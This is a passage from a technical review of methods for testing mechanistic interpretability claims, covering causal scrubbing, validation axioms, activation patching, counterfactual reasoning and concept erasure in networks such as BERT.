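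- They remove variation that the network may respond to. Suppose dropout has trained a network to use a backup whenever a certain component is zero. Setting the component to zero makes it look irrelevant, while resampling shows that the network normally relies on it.

Li and Janson would attribute much of the damage from resampling in the backup case to spoofing, where the component passes false information to the rest of the network. Spoofing distorts a measure of what the network loses without the component. But causal scrubbing tests the claim that the network doesn't use the component's information, and the network's response to false information from the component is evidence against that claim.

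The method compares average losses rather than full output distributions because some of a network's behaviour may be noise. Matching the full distributions would require explaining that noise, even for an untrained network that does nothing interesting. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues add in an earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, that even a perfect match in input-output behaviour would not prove claims about the network's internals.

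A reader of the appendix objected that equal losses can conceal very different outputs. If a network computes sin(x) and the correct answer in the test data is always 0, a scrubbed network that computes cos(x) can have the same squared error. One of the researchers replied that the loss should fit the question, so someone asking why the network computes sin(x) should measure the distance from sin(x). The reply also correctly pointed out that comparing outputs misses mechanisms that cancel out, since a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) has the same output as one that computes sin(x) once. Still, comparing outputs input by input would have caught the error in the agreement example, where scrubbing changes the verb's probability by 0.2 in half of all runs.

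### Results on two small transformers

Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass on all the important information. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88% after adding an account of how the first two heads work, 84% after adding one for the third head, and 72% after adding both. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

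The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text, they predict "B" after the next "A". A simple version of the standard explanation scored 35% on a two-layer model. The researchers raised the score to 86% by revising the explanation so that the heads could match three consecutive words or word fragments instead of one, and information could flow along several more paths.

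A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret such scores. A score near 95% would have suggested an explanation was basically correct, but it was unclear whether a lower score meant the explanation was mostly right or nearly useless. In a later review, one of them described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to leave the field.

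### False hypotheses that pass

The cancellation in the agreement example can also occur in real networks. For instance, some heads in the IOI circuit make the right answer less likely. A hypothesis that leaves out such heads can overstate how much the mechanism it describes contributes, which can hide that it also omits other useful mechanisms.

The appendix constructs a more extreme case. A network is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number, which it can't compute. In easy mode, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1, so the network guesses. In hard mode, they score 10 and −20, so it answers "I don't know", which scores 0. Its average over both modes is 0.25. The false hypothesis is that the network gives the correct answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing then replaces each hard input with a random input that has the same answer according to the hypothesis. Half the time, this is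 an easy input on which the network happens to guess the bit that the hard input requires. The scrubbed network therefore averages 5 in hard mode and 0.25 in easy mode, or 2.625 overall, about ten times the original network's average.

A hypothesis can also pass because it allows few swaps. Causal scrubbing exchanges activations only between inputs that have the same value in M. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, few pairs of inputs will qualify. A hypothesis that keeps all inputs distinct at every node allows no swaps, so it scores 100%.

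Redwood Research replies that interpretability explanations are defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn even a good argument for one, unlike a mathematical proof. The researchers propose letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis. If the added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis was incomplete. In the agreement example, adding the nearby noun would change both the 83% and 125% scores to 100%, which would expose the omission. In balanced sentences, the score would stay at 100%, so the adversary would find nothing. The researchers also had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the network's computation differently.

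Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial graphs with known structure. Causal scrubbing identified true hypotheses accurately and could measure how wrong a hypothesis was, but they found some false hypotheses it could not distinguish from true ones. In one example, a node holds 1/x for a positive number x but is hypothesized to hold x. Two inputs have the same x exactly when they have the same 1/x, so both descriptions allow the same swaps, and neither causal scrubbing nor IIA can distinguish them.

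### Axioms that check the intermediate steps

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, directly compare the network's intermediate values with the interpretation's. They treat the network and the interpretation as chains with the same number of steps. Let hᵢ(x) be the network's activation after step i, and let gᵢ be the rest of the network, so that the network's output is f(x) = gᵢ(hᵢ(x)). Let Mᵢ be the i-th step of the interpretation, and let uᵢ(x) be the interpretation's value after that step.

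Two functions translate between the chains. The abstraction function αᵢ turns an activation into a value of the interpretation, as a probe or an alignment map does. The concretisation function γᵢ turns such a value back into an activation. Each axiom requires an equation to hold with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs from D, at every step.

| Axiom | Equation | What it checks that IIA does not |
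|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(hᵢ(x)) = uᵢ(x) | whether the intermediate values match, including errors from earlier steps |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(hᵢ(x)) = Mᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁(x))) | whether each step is right by itself, even if the output hides a mistake |
| Prefix replaceability | f(x) = gᵢ(γᵢ(uᵢ(x))) | whether the interpretation can replace all the steps so far |
| Component replaceability | f(x) = gᵢ(γᵢ(Mᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁(x))))) | whether it can replace a single step |

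The replaceability axioms require an intervention, but the equivalence axioms do not. The intervention replaces a component's activation with one that γᵢ computes from the interpretation's value alone, whereas an interchange intervention copies the component's entire activation from a run on another input.

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each step is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the first i steps together could be wrong on up to i% of inputs, so after 100 steps there is no guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues also state two informal axioms, which they don't test. These require that a compiler could turn the interpretation into a network with the same weights as the original, or at least the same architecture.

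### The test on 2-SAT

In a 2-SAT problem, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. An example is "(a or b) and (b or not c)". Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. Their interpretation has three steps:

1. The first layer reads the formula as a list of clauses.
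2. In the second layer, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under particular assignments, of which there are 32.
3. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

They described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron is active if the formula is true under any assignment on a short list. The other uses small decision trees, which allow some assignments to keep a neuron inactive.

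The table gives ε for the decision trees, as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The second number in each cell comes from a check in which Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses from the first step with random ones.

| Axiom | Clauses | Neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% / 9.6% | 18.2% / 21.2% | 1.3% / 3.2% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% / 9.4% | 18.2% / 18.2% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
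| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% / 5.8% | 1.3% / 3.1% | 1.3% / 3.2% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% / 5.8% | 1.3% / 1.3% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

With ten clauses per formula, the deliberate errors affect almost one formula in ten. The component axioms detect these errors only at the first step, while the prefix axioms also show how far they spread. Most of the errors don't change the final answer, because one wrong clause often doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfiable.

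The weakest part of the interpretation is its account of the neurons. The simpler description was wrong about their states on 30.9% of formulas, against 18.2% for the decision trees. But substituting the simpler description for the first two steps changed the network's answer on only 0.29% of formulas, against 1.3% for the trees. Testing only outputs would therefore have made the worse account of the neurons look better.

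The replaceability results also depend on a choice in γ that can hide gaps in the interpretation. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they substituted the interpretation. Without this amplification, the substitution changed 24.9% of answers for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simpler description. They suggest that the network's output sometimes depends on moderate activity from several neurons together, which "any neuron is active" leaves out.

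The axioms also need discrete values, and how a researcher makes values discrete can determine the result. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The match was perfect when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effects on later steps. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, ε was 100% for both equivalence axioms.

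The choice of α matters in the 1/x case too. If α has to be linear, prefix equivalence can expose the false description, because no straight line meets the curve 1/x at more than two points. But if α can be any function, it can compute 1/x itself, and the false description passes the test.

### What each approach rejects

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method it compares accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. The axioms differ from the other approaches in similar ways. For example, the network that adds three digits has units that hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, but only the unit holding i + j + k affects the output.

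| False hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | IIA | Axioms | Exact causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output adds the first and third units | rejects | rejects | can accept | rejects |
| The second unit holds twice the total, and the output copies it | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| The first unit holds i − j, and the output ignores it | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |

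The axioms can accept the claim that the output adds the first and third units because γ can fill in the second unit with their sum, and every equation then holds with ε = 0. All four axioms take the network's activation and the interpretation's value from the same input, so they don't test what happens when the first unit holds a value from another input. An interchange intervention puts such a value in the first unit, and the output doesn't change. Causal scrubbing rejects the claim because it resamples the second unit, which the hypothesis leaves out.

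Causal scrubbing accepts the doubled total because doubling doesn't change which inputs have the same value, and because the method never compares M's answer with the network's. IIA and the axioms both make that comparison.

No test based on outputs can refute the claim about i − j, because it concerns a unit that has no effect. Prefix equivalence refutes it, since the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give all three units the same values but differ in i − j. An exact causal abstraction fails for the same reason.

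Exact causal abstraction rejects all three hypotheses, but it would also reject a nearly correct hypothesis over a single mismatch. The other approaches tolerate some error and measure it differently. Causal scrubbing averages the loss, so a mismatch on one input can offset a mismatch on another. IIA and the axioms avoid this by counting each mismatch separately. But the axioms replace only one step or one prefix at a time, and Palumbo and colleagues note that if two parallel components do the same job, one can hide a mistake in the description of the other. They propose replacing every possible set of components to catch such mistakes, but have no efficient way to do it.

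## Starting from the claim the intervention is meant to support

Suppose a researcher overwrites the output of an attention head in BERT, and the verb changes from "waves" to "wave". This supports the claim that the head affects agreement on the sentences tested. It does not support the claim that BERT stores the subject's number in that head, or that agreement always depends on it. Joshi and colleagues argue that nobody can judge an intervention without knowing which claim it is meant to support. They ask the researcher to state three things:

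- The estimand: the quantity that would answer the question if the researcher could compute it exactly.
- The intervention class: the changes the researcher may make, such as swaps between sentences that differ only in the subject's number.
- The equivalence class: the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for every explanation within an equivalence class and different values for different classes. For example, causal scrubbing can't distinguish a node that holds x from one that holds 1/x, so the two descriptions are in one equivalence class. Whether the node holds the same value for two inputs is identifiable, because the answer is the same under both descriptions, but which number it holds is not.

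A wider intervention class can separate explanations that a narrower one cannot. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. How finely a researcher needs to separate explanations depends on the purpose. For example, a linear classifier works just as well after an invertible linear map has mixed the activation's coordinates. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering requires finding the right subspace, and that editing a stored fact requires finding the individual coordinates.

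### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl's theory of causation sorts questions into three levels. The table applies them to subject-verb agreement, where x₀ is one particular sentence.

| Level | Question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activation predict the subject's number? | P(Z given h(x)), compared with P(Z) |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activation change the verb, on average over D? | average of m(g(h̃, x)), compared with the average of m(f(x)) |
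| Counterfactual | BERT chose "wave" for x₀. Would it have chosen "waves" if the activation had been h̃? | the output for x₀ with h set to h̃ and everything else about that run held fixed |

Evidence from one level is not generally enough to answer questions at a higher level. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers at the two higher levels. For example, a probe can read the idle unit in the adding network (association), although changing that unit has no effect on the output (intervention).

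Two machines can have the same average effects under intervention but different counterfactuals. Suppose each machine flips a fair coin to choose between "wave" and "waves". The first prints the chosen word whatever the value of h. The second prints the chosen word when h is 0 and the other word when h is 1. Setting h to either value makes both machines print each word half the time, so average effects can't distinguish them. But in any particular run, changing h would have changed the word only on the second machine.

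### What a probe, a patch and a steering vector measure

Joshi and colleagues write down what a method measures and compare it with what researchers conclude from it. For agreement, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | What the experiment measures | What researchers may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Probe q | the probability that q(h(x)) = Z(x), for the best q in the chosen family | BERT encodes the subject's number in h |
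| Patch from x′ to x | average over pairs of m(f(x)) − m(g(h(x′), x)) | h is the mechanism for agreement |
| Steering vector v with strength α | average over x of m(g(h(x) + αv, x)), as α varies | v is BERT's variable for number |

The probe's estimand is associational, so probing does not show whether BERT uses the information. The other two estimands are interventional. A patch shows that changing h shifts the output, but other components might perform the same function.

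Likewise, controlling the verb with a steering vector doesn't prove that BERT normally uses that vector. The vector may also mix number with other properties. Joshi and colleagues would consider the evidence stronger if the vector also worked on new kinds of sentences, affected only the intended property, and combined with the rest of the computation as a causal model predicts.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

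Patching can run in two directions, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls denoising and noising. Both use a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not. In denoising, the researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore it. In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activation it replaces was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

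The results can differ greatly. Suppose a component C combines the signals from A and B, and both signals are right on the clean prompt and wrong on the corrupted prompt.

| How C combines A and B | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | no effect | breaks the behaviour |
| A or B | restores the behaviour | no effect |
| A + B | restores part of it | breaks part of it |

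The first two rows come from Heimersheim and Nanda. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the sum and proves in general that noising and denoising both find every input to a sum, but only noising finds every input to an "and" and only denoising finds every input to an "or". A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss components in a predictable way. Backup heads behave roughly like an "or", though Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these heads usually compensate only in part, so noising still shows a reduced effect.

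A component can also be "sufficient to restore" an answer without being able to compute it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the input words and the head's output.

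Both tests also detect only what differs between the prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that makes the model answer with a country, since that component does the same thing in both runs. For subject-verb agreement, the researcher must also say which behaviour the claim concerns. Copying an activation from "The man with the children" into "The men with the children" might change "wave" to "waves". If it does, the copied activation was sufficient to restore "waves", and the one it replaced was necessary to maintain "wave".

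Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, but they treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, so average effects can't establish it. Necessity also doesn't imply uniqueness, since both inputs to an AND gate are necessary for it to output true.

Mueller adds that researchers can't safely chain such results, because dependence in networks is generally not transitive. For example, suppose A is 1 or 2 on every input, B copies A, and the output is "yes" if B is positive. Patching A from 1 to 2 changes B, and setting B to zero changes the output, but patching A never changes the output. Someone reading a diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output would wrongly conclude that it does.

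### Whether counterfactuals about a network can be computed

Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about networks as unverifiable without further supervision. They follow Pearl's recipe for answering such questions:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background factors that nobody observed.
2. Action: set the chosen variable to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the background factors held fixed.

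They consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask whether it would have answered "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the activation from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out the action step but lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

The obvious objection is that a network is deterministic and a researcher can rerun it. Abduction is hard in the case of a patient who took a drug and recovered, because nobody can observe everything that affected the recovery or repeat the same week without the drug. But a network's weights and prompt determine all its activations, and the researcher has both, so there is nothing hidden to infer. The network's own computation is the structural model. Running "The Eiffel Tower is in" again with the fifth layer overwritten therefore gives the exact counterfactual output. Two runs are likewise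 enough to compute Joshi and colleagues' own estimand for necessity, which is whether setting a component to zero would have changed the output on x₀.

This objection seems right for outputs that the network computes, such as BERT's probabilities for "wave" and "waves", but it needs a qualification when a language model draws its next word at random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes the draw in the causal model. A random number from a Gumbel distribution is added to each word's score, and the word with the highest total is picked, which gives every word its usual probability. Each word is then a deterministic function of the prompt, the language model and the random numbers, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains.

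Suppose a model gave "waves" a probability of 88% and drew it, and an intervention lowers that probability to 50%, leaving 50% for "wave". Running the model again with new noise would give "wave" half the time. But the original draw is evidence about the noise in that run. Of every 100 possible draws, 88 lead to "waves" in the original run, and 50 of those still do after the intervention. The chance that this particular "waves" would have been "wave" is therefore 38/88, or 43%. A researcher who recorded the noise can determine which word the model would have drawn. Without that record, the 43% depends on the assumption about how the model draws words, because other methods with the same probabilities can link the two runs differently, as the coin example showed.

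A counterfactual about a property that humans have named, such as "if BERT had encoded a plural subject, it would have chosen 'wave'", remains uncertain. To test it, the researcher has to choose an activation that means "plural subject, everything else the same", and there may be several candidates. In the earlier example with two overlapping probes, moving the activation from (2, 1) to either (−2, 1) or (−2, 4) reversed the reading of the subject's number equally. If the rest of the network chooses "waves" whenever the first value plus 0.6 times the second is positive, the total is 2.6 before the edit, −1.4 at (−2, 1) and 0.4 at (−2, 4), so only the edit to (−2, 1) changes the verb. Both results are exact, but it is uncertain which edit, if either, matches the words "if BERT had encoded a plural subject".

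### When an edit counts as an intervention on a property

This difficulty already arises at Pearl's second level. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) distinguishes an action, which someone performs in the world, from an intervention, which is an operation in a causal model. A model predicts the effects of interventions, so testing it requires an interpretation, which is a rule for determining which actions count as which interventions.

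They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until B is 5 and A has its original distribution, and she declares her prediction confirmed. But she accepted an action as an intervention on B only if it left A's distribution unchanged, so her prediction would also have succeeded if B caused A.

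Jørgensen and colleagues call an interpretation circular if it counts an action as an intervention exactly when the action has the effects that the model predicts for that intervention. Under such an interpretation, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data. They then list five properties that an interpretation should have:

- D0: an action that counts as an intervention gives the targeted variables the behaviour that the intervention specifies.
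- D1: if an action has exactly the effects the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: an action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- D3: whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
- D4: an action that creates dependencies the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

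They prove that D1 to D4 together make the interpretation circular for every action that changes the observed distribution, although each looks reasonable on its own. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. By D4, its effects fit the model's graph, so some intervention b, perhaps on all the variables at once, predicts exactly those effects. If we consider only b and d, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, b and d must then predict the same effects, so d predicts exactly what happened and the model can't be wrong.

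To avoid this problem, a researcher has to give up at least one property. They can give up D1 and count only interventions that make a variable independent of its causes. They can give up D2 and let an action count as an intervention on one variable even if it also changes others. They can also count only the simplest action that produces the intended value, as judged by some outside measure of simplicity.

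In their cholesterol example, a heart disease score equals twice the "bad" cholesterol minus the "good" cholesterol, plus noise, but the model includes only total cholesterol. Based on observational data, the model predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5. If the rise is all in bad cholesterol, the score goes up by 2. Under either non-circular rule that restricts interventions in this way, this is a failed prediction. Under the circular rule, the researcher could say that the action had also interfered with heart disease directly.

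Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as a rare exception because a network is itself a causal model, so it is clear what it means to set a neuron to a value. But the subject's grammatical number is not a neuron, and a claim about it needs an interpretation. A researcher who predicts that an edit to number will change the verb, and blames damage to other properties whenever the verb stays the same, is reasoning like Sofia. The researcher can avoid this by using Harding's probes to accept or reject an edit before seeing BERT's output. Harding also suggests treating an unexpected output as evidence of a side effect, but this is safe only if the researcher can check for that side effect independently.

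Distributed alignment search carries a similar risk because it chooses directions that produce the predicted outputs on its training pairs, so only results on new pairs can test the claim.

### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, extracted claims, and rated both the level of evidence that each claim's method could provide and the level that its wording suggested. For example, the codebook put probing at the level of association, patching at the level of intervention, and the words "encodes" and "the circuit" at the level of counterfactuals. One claim had no valid score.

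| Wording compared with the method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No higher | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level higher | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels higher | 23 | 12.4% |

The wording therefore went beyond the method in 53.5% of claims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain it. The average rate per paper was highest for circuit discovery, at 64%, and lowest for applied work, at 35%.

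Joshi and colleagues present this as a measure of how readers might take the wording, not of whether the findings are true. The coding treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". When they stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47.0%, and they regard 47–54% as the robust result.

The disagreement between annotators was much larger. Seven language models scored the same claims with a fixed prompt, and the share in which they found a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found a gap in only 41.9%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement was 0.66 on the method's level and 0.56 on the wording's level. The second figure was below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. Agreement on confidence ratings was close to chance, at 0.11. The original annotator's confidence fell from 4.94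 out of 5 to 4.04 as the gap grew, but this may be particular to that model. People checked 43 claims in 12 papers and found that 16% of the claims needed corrections.

The paper also assigns levels inconsistently. Its checklist for authors places "X encodes Y" at the level of association, but its codebook places it two levels higher. The checklist classifies interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, while the codebook classifies them as interventional. The codebook also treats "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim because it implies uniqueness, but another appendix correctly explains that uniqueness depends on whether the evidence rules out other explanations, not on the claim's level. The study gives good reason to define words such as "encodes", but the 53.5% depends heavily on the codebook's definitions.

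### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state the assumptions that let them infer it from their data. They list what each kind of interpretability experiment assumes:

| Method | Assumptions | Why the usual score doesn't test them |
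|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | the chosen components cover all causal pathways; patching doesn't activate dormant ones; the output measure captures the behaviour | an effect can pass through other pathways |
| Sparse autoencoders | the features are the network's own, can't be split further, stand for one concept each, and include everything relevant | steering a feature shows that it has an effect, not that it is a basic unit |
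| Causal abstraction | the alignment holds up under intervention; the search found a real alignment and not a statistical artefact | the search may have learned an alignment that only fits the score |
| Probing with ablation | the property is in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that property | a null result may mean that the property is spread out |

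Lin and Liu examined ten papers, chosen to cover these methods, and found that none had a section on such assumptions. In five, the researchers offered a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and in three more they did so partially. One person coded all ten papers. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. They counted between 19 and 26 papers in which researchers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how the coders resolved disagreements. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they were very unlikely to find a section in the main text, and their failure to find one adds little to the result from the first ten papers.

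Their proposal does not depend on these counts. They want authors to:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refuting result for each core assumption;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

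Authors who make no causal claim would be exempt. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

They apply the proposal to the IOI circuit and criticise Wang and colleagues for not addressing the possibility of parallel pathways. This criticism is partly unfair, because Wang and colleagues reported that backup heads take over when a researcher ablates the name movers. But their finding shows why a written list of assumptions would help. It contradicts the assumption that an intervention does not activate dormant pathways, so a paper that stated this assumption would also have to explain which of its claims about the circuit still hold without it.

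## Whether a property can be removed or only changed

One of the assumptions Lin and Liu list is that an edit removes all of the property it targets. Researchers disagree about whether that is a sensible aim. Some see erasing a property as the natural way to test whether a network uses it. Others argue that researchers should change the property's value instead, because every input has the property and erasing it creates an activation that no real input would produce.

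*Amnesic Probing* argues for erasure by analogy with ablation. If BERT relies on a word's grammatical role to predict words, it should predict them less accurately once that information is removed. Erasure also needs only one edit per word, whereas changing the role would mean choosing among 40 alternatives, since the study uses 41 roles. A null result can also be informative. A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

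The objection is that the subject of an English verb is almost always either singular or plural, so BERT's training text contained few subjects that were neither. Some sentences, such as "The sheep ___ at us", do leave the number open, and a researcher could compare activations from these sentences with activations from which number has been erased.

Researchers can also interpret an erased activation by turning it back into text. In *Converting Representational Counterfactuals to Natural Language* (2024), Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues edited gender in vectors representing short biographies, then used a trained model to turn each edited vector back into a biography. After erasure with LEACE, the texts often mixed pronouns. One began with "He" and ended with an illness that had "given her perspective". Human readers identified each gender about equally often, and could not tell in some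 cases. When the edit instead matched the average and spread of the other gender's vectors, readers identified the intended gender in over 96% of cases.

The even split suggests that LEACE removed its target. But the resulting texts usually contained two genders rather than none. Part of the reason may be that the model that generated them was trained on unedited biographies and had to produce some output.

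### How erasure can damage other properties

A more practical objection is that many erasers rely on probes, which can use properties other than the one they are meant to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can do this even when the intended property is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest activation.

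Suppose an activation has two values, the first for the subject's number and the second for the nearby noun's number, with positive values for plural. Four activations occur equally often:

| Activation | Subject | Nearby noun | After the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | plural | plural | (0, 0) |
| (3, −1) | plural | singular | (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | singular | singular | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | singular | plural | (−2, 2) |

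A probe for the subject's number that uses only the first value is always right and has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both values equally is also always right, but its margin is 1.41, so training selects it. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which gives the last column. A classifier that uses only the second value, and so never used the subject's number, loses the information it needs to classify half of the activations. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the subject's number.

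The two numbers are independent in this example, so balancing the sentences doesn't help. The probe goes wrong because the two numbers match in the activations closest to the boundary.

*Amnesic Probing* includes two controls against false conclusions, but neither is sure to catch this error. The first compares the damage from the targeted edit with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. In an activation with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction would barely affect the nearby noun's number, so the targeted edit would still seem unusually damaging. The second gives the network the correct value of the erased property, retrains the later layers, and checks whether performance recovers. Here it would recover completely, because adding 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one restores the second value exactly. The paper warns that later layers may use the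 supplied labels to make up for unrelated damage.

Kumar and colleagues looked for the same failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers only on examples where a property had a single value, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP to remove the property. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the property was correlated with the right answer in the data given to INLP. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60% under the same condition.

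Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In an artificial task where the property was sentence length, Kumar and colleagues stopped it when accuracy began to drop. At one fairly strong level of correlation, changing the length then moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the "removal". They recommend testing any eraser on a classifier known not to use the property.

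### Erasers that do not train a probe

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on probes will fail similarly. LEACE and mean projection, which removes the directions between the groups' average activations, do not need a probe. In the table above, the averages for plural and singular subjects are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Both methods therefore change only the first value and leave the nearby noun's number intact. If the subject's number and the nearby noun's number were correlated overall, the averages would also differ in the second value, and the conflict that He and colleagues identified would return.

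Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic probing experiments on BERT with these two erasers. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any erasure. The table shows its accuracy after applying each eraser and after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
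|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Basic part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

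For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. In both cases, INLP had removed nearly all 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. The other two erasers passed this control for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct grammatical roles and retrained, accuracy returned to about 97% with either of the other two erasers but to only 87% with INLP.

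This is good evidence that erasure can be a usable test. The size of the effect is less certain, since erasing grammatical roles lowered BERT's performance by 14.6 percentage points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

To compare erasing a property with changing it, researchers need a measure that applies to both. Canby and colleagues measure each edit with validation probes, which are trained separately from the probes that guide the edit, on different sentences and only on unedited activations. Balancing the validation probes' training sentences, as described earlier, keeps the probe for one noun's number from partly detecting the other noun's number.

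Let P be the validation probe's prediction for the target property Z after the edit, and let k be the number of values Z can take. The completeness of a removal intervention is

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · TV(P, U),

where U gives every value the same probability. The factor k/(k − 1) makes the score run from 0 to 1. For a value-changing intervention with the new value z′, completeness is

c = 1 − TV(P, "certainly z′"),

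which equals the probability that the probe gives to z′. If Z has more than two values, Canby and colleagues average over the possible new ones.

For a property that should stay the same, let Q be the validation probe's prediction before the edit and Q̃ its prediction afterwards. Selectivity is

s = 1 − TV(Q̃, Q) / m, with m = max(1 − min Q, max Q),

where m is the greatest distance from Q that any prediction could have. With several such properties, s is the average over them. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the averages C and S over all test activations:

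R = 2CS / (C + S).

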